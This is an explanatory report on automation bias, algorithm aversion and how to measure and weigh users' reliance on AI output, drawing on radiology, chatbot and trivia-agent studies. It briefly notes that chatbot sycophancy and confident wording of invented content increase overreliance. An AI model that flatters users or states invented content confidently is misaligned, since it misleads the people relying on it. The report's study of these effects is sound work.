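# Calibrating user trust in AI: countering automation bias and weighing the costs of reliance errors

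## What automation bias is and when it appears

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation and have since found it among doctors who use diagnostic software and among chatbot users. It matters to anyone who designs or buys an AI product because an accurate product does not guarantee accurate decisions by its users. They adopt all of its errors if they accept every output and get no benefit if they accept none.

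The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong output, as when a radiologist calls a patient back because software marked a harmless shadow on a scan. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a tumour in an image the software left unmarked. Omission errors are harder to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers went through 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately stocked it with errors, so Sánchez treats the result only as a signal.

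### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust is the user's attitude towards the AI, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the user accepts or rejects the AI's output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that the two do not rise and fall together, because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it. Trust can also change without changing the decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), a study of radiology residents, some residents changed only their confidence and not their rating, and the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI over their own first judgment. Surveying users' trust therefore gives a team rather little information about whether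 those users accept wrong outputs.

Reliance is behaviour, so it can be compared with whether the AI's output was correct. The user can accept or reject an output that is right or wrong, which gives four outcomes.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| Output is wrong | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

A missing alert counts as an output here, so a user who takes it for an all-clear when there was something to find has overrelied on the AI. Correct rejection does not guarantee a correct answer, since a user can replace the AI's mistake with another. Overreliance does not prove automation bias, because someone who checks an output carefully and misses the flaw is in the same cell of the table as someone who never looked. The table also has no cell for outputs that are neither plainly right nor plainly wrong. Ibrahim and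 colleagues note that the output of a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is often partly correct or a matter of opinion.

Formal measures of reliance start from these cells, but the share of wrong outputs that users accept and the share of right outputs they accept are already quite useful. A good product keeps the first low and the second high. Tracking only one is a mistake, because a user who rejects every output has a perfect score on wrong outputs.

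### From automation to chatbots

Later authors cite the psychologists Mosier and Skitka (1996) for the idea of automation bias. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and underreliance "disuse". Misuse can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a US Army report, treated it as an established finding that operators often both misuse and disuse automation.

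*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an industrial example of too much trust and one of too little. The automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. The paper is the usual reference for calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the case at hand. On that view, the ship's crew and the mill operators shared the problem that their trust did not match what their machines could do.

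Chatbots make it harder to match trust to reliability. A navigation system does one job, so its operators can in principle learn where it fails, whereas a chatbot answers questions on almost any subject in the same assured prose. Ibrahim and colleagues list several features that can increase overreliance: a humanlike conversational manner, agreement with whatever the user already believes (sycophancy), and confident wording even when the content is invented. Fluent language plausibly makes automation bias worse than it was with older machines, but Sánchez found no study that tests this directly.

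### How people respond to wrong output

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms using suggestions that the readers thought came from an AI system but that the researchers had prepared. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for what a mammogram shows and how suspicious it looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave readers reason to trust the system, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers.

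These percentages compare readings made with correct suggestions to readings made with incorrect ones. They don't compare aided with unaided reading, so the sixty-point drop among inexperienced readers includes any gain from correct suggestions as well as any loss from incorrect ones. Sánchez adds that no patient's care depended on the readings, and that twelve errors in forty is far more than clinical systems make.

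In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School preprint, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran a similar test with a chatbot. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an intuitive wrong answer and a right one that takes some thought. Participants with access to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer on some questions and the intuitive wrong one on others, each with a short rationale.

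In the first experiment, a laboratory study of 359 people, participants with access to a chatbot opened the chat on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The second figure is the source of the claim that people follow four in five wrong chatbot answers, but it leaves out the questions on which participants never consulted the chatbot. It also includes people who would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway, since participants with no chatbot got only 45.8% of the questions right.

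Accuracy across all questions is a better measure of the harm. It was 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, so wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 points compared with working alone. Participants didn't open the chat on nearly half of the questions, so the drop on those where they consulted it was presumably about twice as large. They were also more confident with the chatbot (77.0% on average) than without it (65.3%), although about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender" and consider it broader than automation bias, in that people stop deliberating altogether. But they only observed participants accepting wrong output on one type of puzzle in a single sitting.

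In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) mainly studied whether people would decline to answer, which neither of these experiments measured. They ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because such details rarely appear in the online text from which language models learn. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, answered almost all of these questions incorrectly. Participants without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in its replication, while those who could ask the AI declined to answer 6% and 3%.

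When no money was at stake, participants with the AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% without it. Their confidence averaged 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 29.6 without the AI. Participants with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would have got right alone.

The last three experiments added money: ten cents for a right answer, minus ten for a wrong one, nothing for declining. Under that rule anyone less than half sure should decline. In the third experiment, which mentioned the rule only at the start, paid participants asked the AI less often and got more right (17% against 10%), but declined no more than before. The fourth repeated the rule beside every question, and there payment had a clearer effect on participants with the AI:

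| Fourth experiment, participants with AI access | Unpaid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Questions put to the AI, out of six | 5.27 | 4.53 |
| Answered correctly | 11% | 16% |
| Declined to answer | 2% | 8% |

In the fifth experiment, the advice appeared on screen whether or not participants had asked for it. Payment again raised the rate of correct answers, from 7% to 14%, and the rate of declining, from 1% to 7%.

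Even when paid, participants with the AI declined fewer questions than paid participants without it, who declined 41% in the fourth experiment and 39% in the fifth. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but they found no sign of this; payment and AI access acted more or less independently. The fourth experiment's figures work out to an average loss of about six cents a question with the AI and half a cent without it.

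The study by Marcoccia and colleagues had tiny stakes and covered a narrow subject. They did not record whether people looked up the answers elsewhere, or test what happens when the AI is usually right. Some current models would not have suited the study. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but were often correct on the others.

In all three studies, the researchers set how often the output was wrong, at twelve times in forty, about half the time, and nearly always. None of the studies gives an error rate for ordinary use. They measure how people respond to a wrong output, so a designer estimating the damage in a product has to multiply by how often wrong outputs occur. If an assistant errs on 2% of cases and its users accept four in five of those errors, they overrely on 1.6% of cases. The acceptance rates in these studies may not hold in ordinary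 use either. People who see an error on every second question have far more reason to grow wary than people who see one in fifty, and vigilance may fade over long use. Professionals, however, have more to lose than participants in an online study, so they may be more careful.

Radiologists using a working AI system did better than the experiment with planted errors might suggest. Sánchez reports that in MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Specificity, the share of healthy women the readers correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists in Sweden may be as easily misled by a wrong suggestion as those in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and still do better with the system than without it.

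### What makes the bias stronger or weaker

Expertise reduces automation bias, though it is unclear how much. In the mammography experiment, false suggestions of too high a category biased inexperienced readers much more than experienced ones, with a mean degree of bias of 4.0 against 1.2. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports an even larger difference between experience levels. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI annotations, some of which marked aneurysms that did not exist. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false marks "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it, while very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune, and experienced readers in the mammography experiment still showed some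 bias. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review for sonographers, describes an experiment on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

Parasuraman and Riley list workload among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation, along with the automation's reliability and consistency. The evidence on time pressure with chatbots is mixed. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, participants given only thirty seconds per question accepted wrong answers about as often as those without a time limit (72.3% versus 74.6%). But in their pooled analysis of all three experiments, time pressure cut the share of wrong answers that people rejected and replaced with the right one by about 12 points, to 6.2%. The share that people rejected but replaced with another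 wrong answer rose to 13.8%. Hurried users may still sense that an answer is wrong but lack the time to work out what is wrong with it.

Difficulty of checking is probably the condition designers can do most about, though the evidence that it contributes to automation bias is indirect. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps in mammography and colonoscopy because the system points to a spot the doctor can look at, whereas checking a full diagnosis in prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. This fits a pathology finding in the sonographers' review, where a deep-learning assistant improved readers' performance overall, but they followed its wrong suggestions on the hard cases.

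Accountability weakens the bias. Marcoccia and colleagues cite work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick from 2000, in which people who were accountable for accuracy relied less on automated aids and made fewer commission errors. Shaw and Nave's third experiment is similar to a modern version of this. They paid some participants twenty cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and showed them at once whether each answer was right. Rejection of wrong chatbot answers rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, and acceptance of right ones rose from 87.6% to 92.2%, so participants became better calibrated and not just more suspicious. Because they received the money and feedback together, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The chatbot's wrong answers still had a strong influence on these participants, who got 45.5% right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a question they answered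 without it.

Some people are also more susceptible than others. In the pooled data, people who scored higher on trust in AI were more likely to follow wrong answers, while those who enjoy effortful thinking or did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to. A trust questionnaire therefore gives some indication of who is at risk.

Some automation bias may have little to do with machines. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

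### Algorithm aversion

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's output, or avoiding the algorithm altogether, when it would have helped. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in 2015, in work on people who abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. Ibrahim and colleagues add other sources of underreliance, including overestimating one's own ability and discomfort with automation. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, lists both automation bias and algorithm aversion among the human factors that can make readers and AI work less well together.

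People sometimes give advice too little weight, so the experiments with planted errors don't show that they are credulous by nature. Marcoccia and colleagues note that in older research on advice, people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, when averaging the two views would have served them better. On structured tasks, though, Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human's. Whether people discount a system's advice or favour it seems to depend on the task and on what they have just seen the system do.

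Underreliance is also easy to miss, because rejecting a correct answer leaves no accident to investigate. It may have occurred in a trial that Sánchez reviews, in which 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial's investigators suggested that some physicians had dismissed correct answers that conflicted with their first impression, and that the physicians had prompted the model badly, but they tested neither explanation.

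Whether people do worse by ignoring an AI depends on how accurate it is, as a rough calculation from Shaw and Nave's second experiment suggests. Among participants without a time limit, those who consulted the chatbot at least twice got 80.0% right where it was right and 20.4% right where it was wrong. Those who consulted it once or never got 51.5% right. With the chatbot wrong half the time, its users averaged about 50%, so the other group did no worse. If it had been wrong only one time in ten and everyone had behaved the same way, its users would have averaged 74%, more than twenty points above the other group. However, participants chose how often to consult the chatbot, and they might behave differently with a better one.

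## Measuring how far users rely on the AI

To measure reliance, a team records users' answers before and after they see the AI's output, then separates the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. Many common measures leave out the initial answer, so they can't distinguish users who followed the AI from users who had already reached the same answer.

### Comparing answers before and after the AI's output

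The most informative cases are those where the user and the AI first disagree and one of them is right. In 2022 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for these cases. Relative AI reliance is the fraction of the time users switched to the AI's answer when they were first wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the fraction of the time they kept their own answer when they were first right and the AI was wrong. Both range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

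Suppose that on 100 cases, clinicians' initial answers were wrong and the AI's were right, and the clinicians switched to the AI's answer on 60. Their relative AI reliance is 60/100, or 0.60. On 40 other cases, their initial answers were right and the AI's were wrong, and they kept their own answer on 30, so their relative self-reliance is 30/40, or 0.75. They gained 60 right answers by switching to the AI's answer and lost 10 the same way, and they missed another 40 by not switching.

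In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) review the simpler measures that researchers often use instead. The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's, so it leaves out the user's first answer. The switch fraction is the share of disagreements on which users changed to the AI's answer, and it doesn't separate good switches from bad ones. The clinicians in the example switched on 70 of 140 disagreements, or 50%. A group that accepted 40 of the AI's corrections and 30 of its errors would also score 50%, but its net gain would be 10 right answers instead of 50.

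The two relative measures need a lot of data because each uses only a small part of it. With 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 0.75 extends about 0.13 either way.

Asking users for an answer before showing them the AI's output can also change how they use it, since people who have committed to an answer may weigh the output differently. If the real product shows its output at once, a team can collect unaided answers in a separate session or from a separate group of similar users. With a separate group, the team can measure how much the AI raises or lowers average accuracy, but can't tell who switched answers.

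### Reasonable bets that turn out wrong

A user can decide sensibly and still accept a wrong output. If an AI is right on nine out of ten cases of some kind, the user alone is right on six, and the user can't tell in advance which case the AI will get wrong, the user should follow the AI on all ten, even though accepting the one wrong output still counts as overreliance.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that judging reliance by outcome leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more. Yet researchers who judge by outcome attribute most of the lost accuracy to people accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests they followed it too often.

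Their alternative judges the user's strategy, a distinction they credit to Fok and Weld (2023). It starts from the reliance level, which is the probability that the user goes with the AI when the two disagree:

reliance level = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ user's first answer)

Guo and colleagues then compare the user with an ideal decision-maker choosing between the same two answers. This ideal decision-maker knows how often the AI and the user are right on cases that look like this one, but not which of them is right this time.

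In an invented example, a user and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 90% of the 60 routine questions and 30% of the 40 unusual ones. The user follows the AI on 50 of the routine questions and 30 of the unusual ones.

| Strategy | Times AI followed | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep the user's answer | 0 | 34 |
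| Always follow the AI | 100 | 66 |
| Ideal choice, case by case | 60 | 82 |
| Ideal choice, but following the AI 80 times | 80 | 74 |
| The actual user | 80 | 62 |

The rational baseline is 66, the higher of the scores in the first two rows, which a person would get by always relying on the better source. The rational benchmark is the ideal score of 82. Combining the user and the AI can therefore add at most 16 points to the baseline.

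The user gets 20 fewer answers right than the benchmark. Eight of these are lost by following the AI too often, since even an ideal decision-maker who had to follow it 80 times would get only 74 right. Guo and colleagues call this the reliance loss. The other 12 are lost by following the AI on the wrong cases, which they call the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap of 16, which gives 0.50 and 0.75. These add up to more than 1 because the user would have done better by following the AI every time. This example counts each right answer equally, but the method also works with money values for different errors.

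In this example, even the ideal decision-maker accepts 6 wrong answers from the AI and rejects 12 right ones, scoring about 0.82 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues treat a score of 1 on both as the goal, but nobody could reach it here without knowing the correct answers. A team that finds a relative self-reliance of 0.80 therefore needs to know what score was achievable before it concludes that its users are careless.

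Estimating the benchmark is the hard part, because it depends on how likely the AI and the user each are to be right given everything visible in the case, and every case may be a different piece of text. Guo and colleagues set an upper limit by treating the outcomes in the data as predictable, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases with a clustering algorithm. A product team can use a cruder method, such as sorting cases by type and by the AI's stated confidence, then comparing users' accuracy with the AI's in each group.

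Campagner and colleagues object that this approach covers following good advice but not rejecting bad advice. This is a fair criticism of the reliance level alone, but the framework also assigns a discrimination loss to a user who follows the AI on the wrong cases. A more serious restriction is that the framework allows only two final answers, the user's or the AI's, so it doesn't cover a user who moves an estimate partway toward the AI's or rewrites the AI's draft.

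### What the reanalysis found

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three experiments from 2019 to 2021, all with AI much weaker than today's.

In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from consulting the participants. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI do better together. They also compared two of its displays, a heatmap that marked words in the review and a statement of the AI's overall accuracy. Reliance loss was similar for both, but discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy statement.

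Bansal and colleagues ran the second experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People using the AI did better than people or the AI alone. Explanations did not improve performance further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people overrely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from which questions they followed it on, not how often they did so.

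In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's immediately. In their original analysis, the researchers found no clear difference between the groups. According to Guo and colleagues, those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

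These results are based on the upper limit for the benchmark, which can exaggerate the discrimination loss because it gives the ideal decision-maker hindsight. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases instead.

When the reliance loss is large, users accept too many or too few outputs overall, so a team should correct the users' general view of the AI, for instance by telling them how accurate it is. A large discrimination loss means that users need help distinguishing cases where the AI is likely to be right from those where it isn't. Explaining how the AI reached its answer may not help them do this.

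In practice, the match between remedies and losses is less clear. The overall accuracy figure in the hotel-review experiment was associated with a lower discrimination loss, and answering first in the re-arrest experiment with a lower reliance loss, roughly the reverse of what one would expect. Guo and colleagues concede that a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other, so a team should measure both again after any change.

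### Two recent measurements

Recent studies that recorded users' first answers have often found more underreliance than overreliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) followed 23 experienced trivia players through 24 tournament games. Each team drafted two AI agents, which ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 1,440 occasions, the players chose an answer, saw each agent's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.6% of the time and their final answers 81.4%. Choosing the better agent on every question would have led to a correct answer 77.5% of the time.

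The players failed to adopt an agent's right answer in 3.7% of the cases where they had first been wrong. They gave up a right answer for an agent's wrong one in 1.5% of the cases where an agent could have misled them. These rates amount to about 20 missed corrections and at most nine adopted errors, so the comparison rests on few decisions. Elsewhere the paper reports that players adopted 94.4% of correct AI answers and rejected 88% of misleading ones. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the first two and would make overreliance the larger problem. The 3.7% and 1.5% rates may also be low because in about half of the cases the players had no first answer or little confidence in it, and so had little to give up.

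Gor and colleagues also measured delegation, which matters for AI agents that act without review. In another part of the game, an agent could answer for its team unless the team had muted it. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than the best moment, often after the agent had lost the team points. Users of such agents have no output to accept or reject beforehand, so a product team has to record the decision to let the AI act.

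Campagner and colleagues analysed four medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. The AI was real in the X-ray study and simulated in the other three. The researchers calculated two ratios for each study. The automation bias ratio compares the odds that clinicians dropped a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one with the odds that they kept it. The self-anchoring ratio compares the odds that clinicians kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right with the odds that they switched. A ratio above 1 means the harmful response was more common.

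| Study | Clinicians | AI accuracy | Final agreement with AI | Automation bias | Self-anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 80% | 81% | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 78% | 72% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 70% | 79% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 80% | 71% | 0.02 | 6.94 |

Clinicians agreed with the AI at almost the same rate on the X-rays and the MRI scans, but they behaved very differently. A rough conversion gives a relative AI reliance of about four in five for the X-rays, one in two for the heart traces, one in three for endoscopy and one in seven for the MRI scans. Relative self-reliance was about three in four or higher for all four.

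The MRI figure may reflect reasonable judgment rather than stubbornness, since the radiologists were right 79% of the time unaided, against 80% for the AI. If their errors were independent of the AI's, the two were about equally likely to be right when they disagreed, so it was reasonable for the radiologists to keep their own answers. They had no way to tell which disagreements the AI was right about, and persuading them to trust it more would have done little to change that. The studies also had only seven and twelve clinicians, so differences between their results may be due as much to who took part as to the type of scan.

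### Why trust questionnaires can't replace behaviour

Two people may both rate their trust in an AI at five out of seven, while one accepts 95% of its correct outputs and 20% of its wrong ones and the other accepts 80% of each. The second person isn't distinguishing correct outputs from wrong ones at all, and the questionnaire wouldn't show this.

People can also trust a system for one purpose and not another. In the trivia tournaments, a team that muted an agent still saw its suggestions on questions the players discussed together. A team could therefore distrust an agent's judgment about when to answer but still value its knowledge, and a single trust rating would miss this difference. Campagner and colleagues note that users may also think well of a system but overrule it because they feel sure of their own judgment in a particular case.

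The word "trust" causes confusion when teams compare studies. Lai and Tan measured trust by how often people accepted the AI's recommendations, which this report calls reliance. Other researchers measure it with a questionnaire. A reader who wants to know whether an interface "increased trust" has to check which one a study measured. A questionnaire can still help a team decide whose behaviour to look at first, because people who score high on trust are more likely to follow the AI's wrong answers.

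### When the user and the AI agree

Relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and the reliance level all leave out cases where the AI gives the same answer as the user. The AI can still do harm in these cases by making the user more confident in a wrong answer. This can happen through correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent. Suppose a user is 80% sure of an answer, which is odds of 4 to 1, and an AI that is right 80% of the time agrees. If the two used separate evidence, the odds multiply to 16 to 1 and the user should be 94% sure. If they both relied on the same textbook passage, the AI's agreement adds no new evidence and the user should stay at 80%. In Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), Amine Bennouna, one of the researchers behind a study of this effect, compared it to an echo chamber.

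The study itself is Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In their model, the user adds up evidence for and against an answer on a scale of log-odds, so that independent pieces simply sum. Someone who neglects the overlap uses

total evidence = own evidence + *b* × AI's evidence

where *b* is the weight they give the AI. Evidence that both hold enters the sum twice. It can then outweigh what only the user knows, and turn a right answer into a wrong one.

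Let *λ* be the share of the AI's evidence that the user already has. Kong and colleagues show that the AI can make such a user less accurate than working alone once *λ* exceeds 1 − *b*/2. It does so whenever the AI's evidence is less informative than the user's own by a certain factor:

AI's informativeness < (*b* + 2*λ* − 2)/*b* × user's informativeness

The factor is 0.8 with full weight on the AI (*b* = 1) and 90% overlap, so any AI less than 80% as informative as the user does harm. It falls to 0.6 at half weight. So giving the AI too little weight can protect people who don't notice the overlap, and training them to trust it more could make them less accurate. The problem disappears when there is no overlap, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also shows for a related model.

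The data are less alarming than the theory. Kong and colleagues used ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a small model from Meta. The workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with an AI, though they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight they should have under the theoretical model. Workers using GPT-4o reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. When their own answer differed from GPT-4o's, they followed GPT-4o 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose the likelier answer followed it 92% of the time and reached 87.7% accuracy. With Llama, the same rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the workers, perhaps because they could read the AI's reasoning, which the rule didn't use.

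A paper about double-counting found mainly underreliance. The results ruled out that workers completely ignored the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's, but did not establish how well they allowed for it. The overlap was small, at about 7% of the evidence for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. It was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and could be higher still in a workplace where the staff and the AI draw on the same guidelines.

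The trivia tournaments give more direct evidence that agreement can mislead. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch to the right answer 60.7% of the time, according to the abstract (the introduction gives 57.6%). When both agents agreed on a wrong answer, players abandoned a right one in more than 10% of cases. Gor and colleagues attribute the failure to switch to confirmation bias. Double-counting could also contribute, since many of the agents ran on the same or closely related models.

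Confidence ratings are one way to measure reliance in these cases. Campagner and colleagues count an agreement as appropriate reliance if both were right and the clinician's confidence rose, or if both were wrong and it fell. But a clinician who was right and already fully confident can't gain confidence, so the case counts against her. A rise in confidence may also be unwarranted if the AI only repeated what she already knew. It may be better to compare how sure users were with how often they were right, across all the cases where they and the AI agree. If they report 95% confidence and are right 80% of the time, agreement is either making them overconfident or leaving existing overconfidence in place. Their confidence before they saw the output shows which of the two is happening.

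### Auditing a live product

A live product usually has no record of what users would have answered alone, and nobody knows at the time which outputs are wrong. A team can still estimate how many right and wrong outputs users accept. It draws a random sample from the logs, asks qualified reviewers to establish the right answers without seeing what the users decided, and checks which outputs the users accepted. The sample has to include cases where the AI raised no alert, or the team will miss omission errors. It can't consist of complaints or corrections, because those cover only the errors that users noticed.

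How precisely a study can measure users' acceptance of wrong outputs depends on the number of errors in the sample. An AI that is right 95% of the time makes about 100 errors in 2,000 outputs. If users accepted 80 of those errors, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. The same sample contains about 1,900 correct outputs, enough to estimate the acceptance rate for correct outputs to within a point or two.

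The required sample grows quickly as the AI improves. These figures assume that users accept about 80% of wrong outputs:

| AI accuracy | Outputs to review for ±8 points | Outputs to review for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | about 2,500 |
| 95% | 2,000 | about 4,900 |
| 99% | 10,000 | about 24,600 |

Comparing two audits takes even more data. If acceptance of wrong outputs falls from 80% to 70% after a redesign, and each audit found 100 errors, the interval around the difference is about 12 points either way, so the team could not tell whether the redesign had worked. These intervals are also valid only if the cases are independent, so they are too narrow if a few heavy users account for most of the errors.

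Even a few reviewer mistakes can distort the measured rate at which users accept wrong outputs. If reviewers wrongly mark 2% of the 1,900 right outputs as errors, they add 38 false errors to the 100 real ones. Users will have accepted most of those 38 because the outputs were right. If they accepted 95%, the measured acceptance of wrong outputs rises from 80% to 84%. Having a second reviewer check every output that the first marks as wrong would remove most of this error with little extra work.

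A team can review fewer outputs by sampling more heavily where it expects errors, such as among low-confidence outputs. It then has to reweight the results to match the normal mix of cases. It can also plant known errors to collect enough of them.

An audit of this kind doesn't show how many of the accepted errors users would have made without the AI. To find out, a team can take a small random share of cases, ask users for their own answer before showing them the AI's output, and calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance from those cases.

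## Weighing the costs of reliance errors to decide which to reduce first

Measures that reduce one reliance error often increase the other. A warning that makes people doubt wrong outputs can make them doubt right ones too. To decide which error to reduce first, a team needs to know how much harm each one does, because accepting a single mistake can do as much harm as forty needless rejections, or less than one. Similarly, Guo and colleagues measure reliance errors by the payoff lost, because any level of reliance does about equally well when the user and the AI are both just guessing.

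### The acceptance threshold

Let p be the probability that an output is right. The cost of overreliance, Co, is the extra loss from accepting a wrong output instead of rejecting it. The cost of underreliance, Cu, is the extra loss from rejecting a right output instead of accepting it. Accepting without a check then costs (1 − p) × Co on average, and rejecting costs p × Cu. Accepting is cheaper when

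p > Co / (Co + Cu)

If accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a right one, the user should accept any output that is more likely right than wrong. If it is nine times as bad, the user should accept only outputs with a probability of being right above 0.9. This is the probability for the case at hand, given everything the user can see, and it may differ greatly from the AI's overall accuracy.

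In an invented example, a company uses an AI assistant to read supplier contracts, and it reads 95% of clauses correctly. If the company rejects a reading, a lawyer reads the clause herself, which takes $50 of her time. A misread clause costs the company $2,050 on average. Accepting a wrong reading therefore loses $2,000 more than rejecting it would have, and rejecting a right one wastes $50. The threshold for accepting a reading is 2,000/2,050, or about 97.6%, which is higher than the assistant's accuracy. Errors from accepting every reading would lose the company an average of $100 per clause, compared with $47.50 from rejecting every reading.

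Medicine has used this rule since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer described the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *The threshold model revisited* explains their version, which also compares the expected utility of the two choices.

So far the example assumes that the lawyer always reads the clause correctly. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, allow for a fallible user. They score a right decision as 1 and a wrong one as −β, charge λ for the effort of solving the task without the AI, and write a for the user's own accuracy. The user should then accept when

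AI's confidence ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

The difference between a right and a wrong decision is 1 + β. In the contract example, that difference is $2,050 and the effort is $50, so the last term is 0.024. The threshold is still 0.976 for a lawyer who never misreads a clause, but it falls to 0.946 for one who reads 97% of clauses correctly. For the second lawyer, accepting the assistant's reading becomes the cheaper choice, at $102.50 against $111.50. Because a three-point difference in human accuracy reverses the decision, a team should measure how accurate its reviewers are without the assistant. The threshold never exceeds the user's own accuracy, however costly mistakes are, because rejecting a more accurate AI adds both work and errors.

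Users who follow this rule ignore the AI below the threshold, so its accuracy on those cases doesn't help them. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to maximise the expected payoff of user and AI together, even at some loss of accuracy. Expected payoff rose on most of their datasets, but the payoff from the actual decisions fell on all four real datasets, which covered credit, re-arrest and hospital deaths. The threshold seems more useful for deciding when to accept an existing model's output than for training a new model.

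### When checking is worth its cost

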